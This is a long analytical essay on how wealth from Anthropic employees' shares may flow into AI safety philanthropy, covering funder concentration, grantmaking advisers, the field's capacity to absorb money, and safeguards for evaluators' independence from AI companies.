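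Large funders' response weakens his argument more. If they bring their own spending forward until the charity gets $3 million this year and $10 million next year, giving everything now does only 1.5 times as much good as splitting it. If they smooth the charity's income completely, the advantage disappears. Coefficient Giving's surge in 2026 was a large step in that direction, so the case for hurrying is probably weaker in December 2026 than it was a year earlier, at least for groups it funds generously.

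### What large funders cannot replace

Small donors have the most effect where large funders will not or cannot pay, which keeps φ close to zero. The clearest example is donations to American political campaigns. *We need unhobbled donors* notes that each person can give a candidate's campaign at most $7,000. Raising $1 million therefore takes at least 143 donors, and a billionaire cannot replace them, though he can fund independent political groups. Anthropic's matching programme doesn't cover political gifts, so employees' pledged money will not compete with these donations.

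The same essay argues that donors should give under their own names, because a public donor can show that a cause is respectable and attract other donors. Coefficient Giving's money cannot replace this public endorsement, and it cannot make a European policy group look locally funded. It also will not support some groups, including some that criticise AI companies.

New money can also add something by funding new projects, because a small sum can decide whether they exist at all. MATS, the mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, was a student side project when Open Philanthropy gave its predecessor $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 at a time. That grant came from a large funder, so small donors aren't the only ones who make good early grants. But one Open Philanthropy grantmaker was saving up for a personal five-figure gift because they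 so often met very good projects that the large funders couldn't support, or couldn't support in time. It makes sense to keep some money back for such projects, even if Kaufman is right about established charities.

Which work is neglected also changes over time. Before Good Ventures reopened its funding for research on digital minds, a gift to that field was unlikely to displace the foundation's money. The same gift may now partly replace a grant the foundation would have made.

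## Who decides where the new money goes, and how funders coordinate

The person who owns charitable money is often not the one who decides where it goes. If Anthropic's staff all took the advice of an existing funder, they could double the money for AI safety without adding any independent decision-makers.

Consider again the hypothetical field in which four funders hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the money, and the effective number of funders is about 2.4. Ten new donors now arrive with equal amounts and double the total. The old funders own 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the larger sum, and each newcomer owns 5%. If shares are counted by who decides, the result depends on whose judgement the newcomers use:

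| How the ten new donors decide | Share of the largest decision-maker | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 30% | 7.7 |
| All follow one new adviser | 50% | 2.8 |
| Six follow the largest funder, four decide alone | 60% | 2.6 |
| Seven follow the largest funder, three decide alone | 65% | 2.2 |
| All follow the second-largest funder | 60% | 2.2 |
| All follow the largest funder | 80% | 1.5 |

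If at least seven of the ten newcomers follow the largest funder's advice, the field is more concentrated than before they arrived, even though that funder now owns only 30% of the money. If all ten follow the second-largest funder, it replaces the largest as the dominant funder.

### The routes open to a busy donor

For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name as part of a plan to help more funders, and it turned its existing programmes into funds that outside donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It invites people who expect to give more than $250,000 a year, although The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that there is no firm minimum and that its advice is free. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna describes the organisation's research as "shared infrastructure"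 that she always wanted other donors to use.

Other donors gave over $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before but at most a fifth of its total. It is unclear how much of this went to AI safety. Coefficient Giving's best-known multi-donor funds aim to reduce lead poisoning and speed up economic growth, and most of the earlier money from other donors went to global health.

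Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants that these funds make. A new donor's money can still reach projects that Good Ventures would refuse to fund, because the donor may not share the foundation's worries about politics or reputation. But adding donors does not correct for mistakes in the staff's judgement, because the same people assess the projects whoever the donor is.

Longview Philanthropy has its own grantmakers. Its smallest product, the Emerging Challenges Fund, is open to anyone. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each on average. Most of Longview's influence comes from advising the very rich. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, an unofficial compilation and so a weak source, reports that Longview has directed more than $89 million to reducing risks from AI. It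 also reports that Longview's separate Frontier AI Fund raised $13 million and gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations, and that Coefficient Giving is Longview's main funder. If so, Longview's grantmakers make their own judgements but are paid largely with Coefficient Giving's money.

Transformer lists the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers with similar services, but does not give the amounts they have raised. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Their pledges for all causes totaled $12.8 billion by early 2026.

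A donor can also spread the decision among several people, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders or Manifund's regrantors. Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab* page puts Manifund's regranting at about $2 million a year, in budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Starting a foundation gives the donor the most control but takes the longest.

| Route | Who selects grants | Money for AI safety | Overlap with Coefficient Giving |
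|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's funds | Its staff | Unclear | Complete |
| Longview | Its staff, or the donor on their advice | More than $89M directed so far | Separate staff, but apparently Coefficient Giving's money |
| Astralis, Effective Institutions Project | Their staff, or the donor on their advice | Unclear | Unclear |
| Founders Pledge | Its staff, or the donor on their advice | Unclear | Separate staff |
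| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A panel of recommenders | About $29M in 2025 | Small, since most of the money is Tallinn's |
| Manifund regranting | Individual regrantors | Part of about $2M a year | Depends on the regrantor |
| A new foundation | Staff the donor hires | None yet | Probably some, through hiring |
| Individual choice | The donor | Unclear | Depends on whom she asks |

### Which routes donors seem to prefer

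Most Anthropic employees apparently do not want to pick charities themselves. A fundraiser who had talked with some of them wrote that they would rather find a fund manager they trust, and that some found direct pitches stressful. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees but that his relationships with donors' advisers might matter more.

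There is less evidence about which advisers they trust. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, Austin Chen said that employees who had already been able to sell shares seemed to be planning to give mostly through Longview. Chen helps run Manifund, which competes for the same money, and was puzzled by their choice. Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new wealth. Executives and other staff may have different preferences. Berger said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

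These are all impressions from before the listing, and no adviser has published how much Anthropic's staff have promised it. But these impressions all suggest that donors will delegate, so the row of the table in which each newcomer decides alone is the least realistic.

Habryka thinks donors should be more suspicious of advisers, including good ones. An adviser wants a donor's money to do good, but also wants the donor to return next year. Because the results of a research grant are hard to observe, the adviser is tempted to recommend projects that sound good to someone who thinks about them briefly. Habryka predicted that many Anthropic employees would feel burned within a year or two, because they would discover that advisers had never shown them some grants for fear of seeming odd and had dropped others to avoid angering another funder.

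He was designing a rival service at the time, so he stood to benefit from this view, but his remedy is still sensible. GiveWell earned donors' trust by publishing its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check, and Habryka complains that Coefficient Giving now does far less of this. A donor who cannot read long reports could at least ask an adviser for a list of rejected projects and show it to someone else.

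### New bodies for the new money

Habryka's service, Lightcone Commons, opened in the summer of 2026 to applications from charities, companies and individuals. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi expected about $20 million of grants in the first round. Zvi also quotes Habryka's argument that a foundation takes years to build and that the best evaluators do not want to work for one particular donor.

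The platform uses the "S-process", a method that Habryka helped build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each recommender states where she would put her first dollars, then her next, and so on. A donor then divides money among the recommenders, and a program simulates the grants that would follow. The donor can see what another $1 million would fund before she commits anything, and can withdraw if she finds the recommenders' reasoning poor.

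In a simplified example, a donor assigns $500,000 to each of two recommenders, Ann and Ben. Both want first to give a testing laboratory the $600,000 it needs. After that, Ann would give $400,000 to a policy group and Ben would give $400,000 to a theory group. They take turns funding the laboratory until each has contributed $300,000, then Ann gives her remaining $200,000 to the policy group and Ben gives his to the theory group. The donor can also see that another $400,000 would fill both remaining gaps.

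Ann could cheat by ranking the policy group first, hoping that Ben will pay for the laboratory. Ben would then spend his whole $500,000 on the laboratory, Ann would add only $100,000, and the theory group would get nothing. Habryka therefore wants the donor to move last, so that she can look for such tricks and give Ann less to spend.

The first money for Lightcone Commons came from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. These are established funders, but the evaluators are partly new. (One of them, Zvi, had already taken part in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds.) Letting new evaluators allocate existing funders' money can reduce concentration without any new wealth. If the 60% funder in the hypothetical field split half its money equally among six independent evaluators, the effective number of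 funders would rise from 2.4 to 6.1. The real effect is much smaller so far. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, and four rounds of $20 million would equal about 8% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 pace for AI safety. The first recommendations were due on 23 October.

Other new organisations are smaller or less advanced. The forum writer who warned in April 2026 of a shortage of grantmakers was setting up Counterfactual Capital, an advisory service for donors interested in neglected parts of AI safety. Chen launched Surplus, an incubator that adds projects to fund but no grantmakers to choose among them. It was intended to help five to ten new organisations build software, some of it for funders.

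Coefficient Giving, the incumbent funder, has also been preparing. Its team that works with outside donors grew from two people to ten in 2025, and in April 2026 it advertised for a managing director of philanthropic advice. Berger may not expect his organisation to have an overwhelmingly dominant role, but it has probably built more capacity to advise new donors than any of the start-ups.

### What goes wrong when many funders decide

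Every group has a reason to approach rich employees directly, because it may lose money to other groups if it holds back. The Information, a technology news site, reported that philanthropies were already talking to AI staff before the listings. If 200 groups each pitch to 100 donors, they make 20,000 pitches. If every group and every donor talks to the same five advisers instead, there are 1,500 conversations. Donors who review the same applicants separately also repeat one another's work, and the few specialists who can assess a technical proposal get the same questions from each donor.

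A more serious problem concerns projects that could do harm, such as research that reveals how to misuse a model or a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against safety rules. When several funders can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project goes ahead. This is known as the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and a 40% chance of wrongly refusing a good one:

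| | One funder | Four funders | Ten funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harmful project gets money | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| Chance that the good project gets nothing | 40% | 3% | 0.01% |

The table assumes that every funder reviews every project and judges independently. It shows both the benefit and the danger of having many funders. Most weak AI safety projects would waste money without doing much harm, so for those the lower row matters more. Requiring every funder to agree would protect against the rare dangerous project, but it would also block most of the good ones.

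Applicants can also exploit funders who do not talk to one another. The fundraiser who described Anthropic employees' preferences had seen groups pitch a project in terms of the donor's values while pursuing a different goal internally. In AI safety, a group might tell one donor that its tests will help American companies sell safe products and tell another that they will build support for a pause. Both claims may be true, and emphasising what a listener cares about is not dishonest. But a donor who later learns that she opposes the group's real aim may stop trusting similar groups as well. The fundraiser worried most about this loss of trust, since these donors could give for many years.

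### What coordination costs

The easiest remedy is for funders to exchange notes, as Coefficient Giving says it tries to do with the OpenAI Foundation. If projects in the ten-funder example need approval from at least two funders, the harmful project gets money 26% of the time instead of 65%, and the good project still goes unfunded only 0.2% of the time.

This works only if the second opinion is independent. If nine funders read the tenth's review and adopt its conclusion, a good project fails 40% of the time, as in the first column of the table. Funders could keep most of the benefit by sharing facts (such as an applicant's other grants, or a past breach of trust) more freely than overall ratings, and by recording their own verdicts before they compare notes, though busy donors will be tempted to skip that step.

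The fundraiser proposed that groups pitch to funds instead of individual employees. A critic on the forum objected that there were few funds, that they were run by people who thought alike, and that the AI funds coordinated heavily, so the proposal would leave a few dozen people in charge. The critic pointed to the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, who had broadened people's idea of what could get funded. A grantmaker in animal welfare also favoured more regranting but, having nearly received an FTX regrant, guessed that the method had wasted a lot. Another participant doubted that Anthropic's staff had the time or desire to set up such a scheme. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the proposal would do less damage once donors could choose among many funds with different views, but it could discourage people from founding those funds if new donors have already settled on the existing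 ones.

Shared platforms reduce paperwork, but whoever runs one can set rules for everyone's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets selected people make quick advances, called speculation grants, between its yearly rounds. Habryka said that in 2026 its managers stopped these advances for advocacy groups, after about 25 organisations had been led to expect money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The recommenders disagreed about many things, but a small board could overrule all of them on this point. Habryka said the episode finally pushed him to start a competitor.

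Matching is another way to bring funders together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes pledges to match outside gifts to a group at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 to 1, up to a limit. Groups that accepted part of their money in this form got a boost in the evaluation. A pledge of up to $300,000 at 3 to 1 pays out in full only if other donors give $100,000, so a group that receives the full amount has more than one supporter. The method favours groups that already know other donors. A new group with an unpopular idea has the greatest need for an independent funder but may be unable to claim the match.

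### Whether the field can absorb the money

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If so, funders' staff counts are a poor guide to how many projects they can assess, because many staff do other work. In late November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators. Coefficient Giving's technical grants came to $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024, and the team made more than 200 of them. The 2025 total is about $52 million per investigator.

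The team had tripled over roughly the same period, and the grantmaker reported that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. According to the April essay, this proved that the field lacked grantmakers rather than worthwhile projects. A former Coefficient Giving employee remembered the organisation leaving good proposals waiting too long, or rejecting them because nobody had time to assess them.

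This is fairly strong evidence about 2025, but the people who chose the grants also judged their quality, before most of the research had results. Better AI models were also making safety research more productive that year, so the supply of good projects may have grown along with the staff. The evidence doesn't show that the next tripling would go as well.

At the share price of 4 December, Anthropic's staff pool could supply between $500 million and $6 billion a year for AI safety, depending on how much is paid out each year and what share goes to the field. If each new grantmaker handles $30 million a year, the low case requires 17 more grantmakers and the high case 200, several times as many as now exist. Making larger grants would reduce the number needed, since one investigation can support a grant of $100 million as well as one of $1 million. But large grants favour organisations that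 are already big, which are the ones Coefficient Giving knows best.

Funders are slow to hire. Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 people across all its causes in 2026, but some candidates for its AI teams could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a company. Three of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025, and in July 2026 it was still recruiting several grantmakers for AI policy. When a funder hires a senior scientist away from a research group, the group also becomes less able to use the funder's money.

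Chen thinks too many people have drawn the wrong lesson from the shortage. Very young undergraduates who had read Ransohoff's forecast often told him they wanted to do something about the coming wealth. He advised them to start projects instead, because good organisations, people and ideas become scarce when money is plentiful. Habryka goes further and doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession, since people who only evaluate work lose touch with how to do it. He proposes that working researchers evaluate applications part-time, each in their own subject.

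Both sides can be right at different times. Another grantmaker helps most when a funder has money and a backlog of good proposals, while another founder helps most once several rich funders have cleared that backlog. Berger sees the two shortages as linked, because helping to create an organisation initially takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, but gives the field somewhere to put money later. If his staff spend 2027 processing the many new donations, they will have less time to help build the groups that could use the money in 2028.

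How fast groups can grow matters most in the high case. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects about $1.8 billion of funding for 2026. If other funders keep giving the same amount, another $500 million would increase funding by 28%, and the field has recently grown much faster than that. Another $6 billion would make funding 4.3 times as large. Organisations that grew by 50% a year would need about three and a half years to reach that level of spending.

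It is harder to add people than money. The MATS mentoring programme accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, in cohorts of around 100, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. Two cohorts a year would supply about 160 researchers. If each researcher costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $500 million would pay for 1,250 researchers for a year. MATS is one of several programmes, and its low acceptance rate suggests that it could expand, though the next applicants may be weaker. Much of the remaining money could go to computing power without any hiring, so a field short of people could still spend more than these figures imply.

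One participant in the forum discussions doubted that AI safety could use much more money well, except in politics, where it might backfire. The April essay also identified politics as the gap. It argued that charitable research was "flush with money" while groups that lobby for laws were short of it, and that individual donors should switch to funding the lobbying groups. This is consistent with the complaints about unfunded research, because a research group may be waiting for a grantmaker's attention, while a lobbying group may already have that attention but lack cash. Anthropic's match covers only registered charities, which American law allows to lobby only to a limited extent, so most of the staff pool will go to charitable work, which already has more money.

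Groups also have to decide whether to grow before the money arrives. A forum user recalled that many people, perhaps hundreds, left their jobs to start AI safety projects when FTX was giving, and then had to compete for the funding the field had before FTX. A group that expects Anthropic money can limit this risk by spending early gifts on computing power and fixed-term posts, and waiting for signed multi-year grants before it hires permanent staff. If most groups are that careful, the money will be spent slowly. Habryka expected much of what donors committed in 2026 to sit in bank accounts, and more than a third of American donor-advised accounts make no grants in a given year.

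## Whether grantees can stay independent of AI companies

Some AI safety groups test companies' models for dangerous abilities, criticise the companies in public or advise governments on how to regulate them. If these groups depend on donations from Anthropic's founders and staff, their income will rise and fall with the share price of a company they are supposed to judge. Groups that depended on Coefficient Giving already had a reason not to criticise it, but Coefficient Giving doesn't build the systems they examine.

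Grantees' independence is more directly in question when an AI company controls the money. Anthropic's managers and board control its Public Benefit Fund, and OpenAI arguably controls the OpenAI Foundation, since most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

### How gifts could change what a group says

A donor could attach a condition to a gift, such as the right to approve a report before publication. No Anthropic employee is publicly known to have done this, and a group can refuse a condition it dislikes.

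Grantees can censor themselves even when donors attach no conditions to their grants. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $10 million is about to publish a damaging report on Anthropic, and 20 Anthropic employees provide $6 million of that budget, or $300,000 each. If the report lowers the share price by 1% and the donors give a fixed percentage of their holdings, the evaluator loses $60,000 a year. If two donors take offense and stop giving, it loses $600,000. Fear of offending donors is therefore a much stronger reason to soften the report than concern for the share price.

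The share price matters more to a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI development, because if its campaign leads to a law that halves Anthropic's value, the $6 million will also fall by half.

Donors can also shape a field without changing what any group says, because they tend to fund groups they already agree with. Those groups then hire and publish more, while their critics stay small. This selection is hard to detect because each group can be honest about its views.

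Finally, a group can lose the public's trust even if the money doesn't affect its work. Transformer quotes a forum user who warned that opponents could easily portray such groups as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

### The critics' case

A forum essay from March 2026 compares the danger to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains influence over the people who oversee it. Some effective altruists who had decided that AI safety was important joined AI companies and became rich. They now plan to give their wealth to groups that share their outlook, including groups that evaluate the donors' employers. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. Its test is whether a group could still publish findings that threaten its donors' interests. A drug institute that depends on a manufacturer fails this test even if its researchers are honest and the drugs work.

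The essay's author expects Anthropic's staff to have similar preferences because they share colleagues, information, advisers and a financial interest. A reader added that the company's hiring may matter even more, since people who doubt its approach are less likely to work there. The author also argues that donors will find it hard to notice their own bias, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes a research group has prevented the way a malaria charity can count the lives it saves. Donors have to rely on the opinions of experts, many of whom work at AI companies.

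The author made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average.
- METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers might lose control of them, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds large government or other non-industry funding.

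The first could easily come true. If other funders keep giving the $1.8 billion a year expected for 2026, money from Anthropic shares will pass 40% of the total once it exceeds $1.2 billion a year, which is 1.2% of what the staff pool was worth on 4 December. The second is the most informative, though groups that demand binding limits might also grow slowly because donors of all kinds doubt that their campaigns will work. The third is a poor test because METR refuses gifts from Anthropic's staff, so it could grow more slowly even if donors had no objection to its findings.

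In the forum discussion of Anthropic's expected listing, another critic predicted that the money would go to technical researchers who would "not rock the boat". He thought Anthropic's staff assume that the alignment problem is solvable, that building more capable models helps to solve it, and that research reduces risk more than activism or regulation does. If those assumptions are wrong, he argued, the research could do harm by reassuring politicians. The essay's author agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical work, but thought alignment research was still worth funding while nobody knows whether the problem can be solved.

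Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. The two organisations do have ties, as Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and Moskovitz was an early investor. But Coefficient Giving's staff may also think that campaigning for a pause is ineffective, or the refusal may have been meant to avoid controversy, as Good Ventures has done with several other causes. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it came from a conflict of interest or an honest disagreement about strategy. It would help if funders published their reasons for rejecting applications, but few do.

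Elmore's charge also shows why the new donors might not help groups like hers. Transformer judged that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned against building superhuman AI, were unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic shares. If the new donors reject the same groups as the old funder, having more donors will do little to fund dissenting groups.

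### What the critics may have missed

Employees do not always agree with their employer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic staff called for a slowdown. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic's staff had also given more than $880,000 directly to political campaigns by the end of March, mostly to supporters of stricter AI rules. But an Anthropic-backed group also supports the two largest recipients.

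These employees still own shares that strict regulation could make less valuable. One of them wrote that this hardly affects their decisions, and that they had considered irrevocably promising all their shares to charity, mainly to show outsiders that an employee could be disinterested. Such a promise would remove the donor's personal stake in the share price, but the charities would still have a stake until someone sold the shares.

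Another reply is that many donors are harder to please than one, so a group has less reason to try. Suppose again that an evaluator gets 60% of its budget from Anthropic's staff, and that any donor has a 20% chance of stopping after a critical report:

| Who gives the 60% | Average loss, as part of the budget | Chance of losing at least half of the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One donor | 12% | 20% |
| Twenty donors who decide separately | 12% | 0.3% |
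| Twenty donors who all follow one adviser | 12% | 20% |

An evaluator with many donors is very unlikely to close because of one report, but the average cost of publishing is the same in every row. The protection also disappears if the donors decide together. Most of Anthropic's staff seem to want someone else to choose their grants, so the third row may be closer to the truth than the second.

Donors can't take back lawful gifts, so a grantee can criticise Anthropic without risking money it already has. That is an advantage over FTX's grantees, who faced clawback. But most groups need a new grant every year or two, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they say.

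### Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers

Grantees' independence matters in practice because Anthropic plans to have outsiders check its safety claims. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. In some cases it must also give a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer, who publishes an assessment. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.

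The policy doesn't mention gifts from employees. A charity that holds Anthropic shares clearly has a financial interest in the company, but one that received cash from an employee last year probably doesn't, in the ordinary sense. The doubtful case is a charity that expects large gifts every year from accounts full of Anthropic shares. It owns nothing in Anthropic, but it would lose income if the company did badly. Another clause may cover the extreme version, since Anthropic does not want reviewers that rely "entirely" on work with AI companies for their income and standing. A group that gets 60% of its income from Anthropic's staff would easily pass that test.

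Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, noted that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the company, according to Transformer. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called outside review both high-stakes and experimental. Anthropic therefore made it compulsory only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Karnofsky worried that requiring review sooner might commit Anthropic to one that no suitable organisation could carry out. Donations from staff could make that shortage worse, because every evaluator that accepts them becomes a less convincing reviewer.

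The rule also leaves out some personal ties. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments in the spring of 2026. Such a shared history can make a reviewer sympathetic even if no money changes hands. METR still seems to be of some use as a critic, since one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

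Anthropic has strengthened the process in one respect. Since 29 April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can request outside reviews and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, record of changes). A later version of the policy kept the ban on financial interests and still did not mention employees' donations. Anthropic also still proposes the reviewers, and no rule on donations can stop a reviewer who wants to be chosen again from having a reason to be lenient.

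### Which gifts grantees accept

METR has the strictest known rule on donations among the main evaluators, and it has become stricter. Barnes wrote in an undated earlier appeal, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was much stricter in practice. The current rule, on METR's *Why donate?* page, excludes all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

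Most public information about other groups' rules comes from a March 2026 article in Transformer. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, and its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received donations from Longview and Jeff Kaufman. These ties matter more for its coverage of Elmore's accusation than for its list of rules, which readers can check with each group.

| Organisation | Companies | Executives | Ordinary staff | Former staff | Donor-advised funds | Latest information |
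|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No money, but free use of models | No | No | Not mentioned | No, if an employee directs the grant | After March 2026 |
| Tarbell | No | No | No, for now | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | March 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Unclear | No published rule | No published rule | Unclear | Unclear | March 2026 |
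| AI Now | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | March 2026 |
| MATS | Yes, at least free use of AI tools | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | March 2026 |

AI Now, a research institute that studies the technology industry, has refused corporate donations since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. FAR AI is a nonprofit that does technical safety research. A group with no rule against corporate donations may still decide case by case whether to accept them.

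The table leaves three routes by which Anthropic's wealth could still reach groups that try to avoid it, one of which is donations from former staff. METR's rule, as worded, allows an employee who resigns in January to donate in February, even if she still owns $20 million of Anthropic shares. More employees will be in that position as the lock-up ends and leaving becomes easier.

Money from AI-company shares can also reach grantees through pooled funds. METR lists Longview's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations among its sources of support. If an employee gives to a Longview fund and Longview's staff choose METR, the grant is probably not "at the direction of" the employee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an early Anthropic investor, and a rule about employees does not cover him. Part of METR's income may therefore already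 depend on Anthropic's share price.

Matched gifts are the most awkward kind for a group that accepts money from staff but not from companies. Under the three-to-one match for early employees, three quarters of the money comes from the company. Across the whole staff pool, the company's matching shares make up about 69% of the total, based on TechCrunch's estimate of staff pledges. Such a group would have to refuse the match or admit that most of a matched gift is company money.

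Donor-advised funds make all these rules harder to apply because the donor can usually stay anonymous. An evaluator with a strict rule has to ask the sponsor about the donor or rely on the donor to exclude herself.

Strict funding rules also make it harder to hire. Barnes said that METR competes with AI companies for researchers and that its fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. A group that gives up the largest new source of money in its field must find other donors or accept that companies will outbid it for staff.

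### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has yet measured how gifts from AI companies' staff affect safety research. Researchers have studied industry money in other fields for decades and found effects ranging from modest to enormous.

The largest review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies report that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of industry-funded ones do.

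The comparison is observational, so part of the gap may arise because companies test drugs they already expect to work. The industry-funded studies looked no worse on most standard measures of quality and better on one, blinding, so a reader could not have found the bias just by checking the methods. The conclusions of industry-funded studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies did.

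Tobacco is the extreme case. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjustment for quality, topic, year and peer review, the odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties, although the small numbers make the estimate very uncertain (confidence interval 16 to 476). The study can't show whether money changed the authors' minds or the industry picked authors who already agreed with it. The second possibility is more relevant to AI safety, because critics expect Anthropic's donors to choose grantees in that way.

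Charitable gifts can have similar effects. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues (2021) studied American companies' foundations and the public comments that nonprofits sent to regulators. Soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. This is the nearest parallel to AI policy groups, though the donors were companies pursuing their own interests.

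A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers the best evidence on how to fix the problem. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned 473 factories to the old system or a new one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

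Gifts from AI-company staff probably have a smaller effect than the funding in these cases. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for and control the data, and tobacco companies recruited scientists to defend their product. An Anthropic employee who gives to an evaluator does none of these things, and many such donors want the evaluator to find problems. METR also takes no fee from the companies it examines, unlike Gujarat's auditors. But AI evaluations leave more room for judgement than dust measurements do, and fewer people can repeat them, so a small bias could last longer.

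### Safeguards

How much protection a group needs depends on what it does. A lab that studies how neural networks work can take Anthropic money with little risk, because other researchers can test its results and Anthropic gains little from a wrong answer. Evaluators that decide whether a model is safe to release and policy groups that advise parliaments need much stricter rules.

A cap on each donor's share of the budget would not be enough, because 20 Anthropic employees could each give 3% and still supply 60%. METR's earlier limit covered lab employees as a group, which works better. If a group has an amount O from other sources and lets linked donors supply at most a fraction c of its budget, it can accept

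cO / (1 − c)

Applied to the whole field, with $1.8 billion a year from other sources, the cap has these effects:

| Highest share from Anthropic-linked donors | Most the field can accept each year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.2B |
| 20% | $0.45B |
| 50% | $1.8B |

At the December share price, the staff pool could supply between $500 million and $6 billion a year. If every group capped linked donors' share of its funding at 20%, groups would turn away some of that money even in the low case. With a 50% cap, they would turn away most of it in the high case. Caps make more sense for the minority of groups that judge companies or help regulate them. Caps would also make independent money more valuable, since under a 20% cap each extra dollar from elsewhere lets a group accept another 25 cents from linked donors.

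In a blind pool, donors give to a common fund without choosing the recipients, and recipients never learn whose money they received. Donors therefore can't attach conditions to grants, and grantees gain nothing by flattering a particular donor. Grantees may still censor themselves, because they will know if most of the pool comes from Anthropic's staff. The pool's managers also need donors to give again, so they may avoid controversial grants. Secrecy can also damage public trust unless the pool publishes its donors' names and the total given by each company's employees.

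Endowments deal with the most important pressure on grantees, the need for the next gift. An evaluator that spends $10 million a year could run indefinitely on $200 million if it earned 5% a year after inflation. It would need about $77 million to cover ten years. Ten such evaluators would need about $770 million for the decade, less than 1% of the staff pool at the December price. If the evaluators sold the donated shares immediately, their budgets would no longer depend on Anthropic's value.

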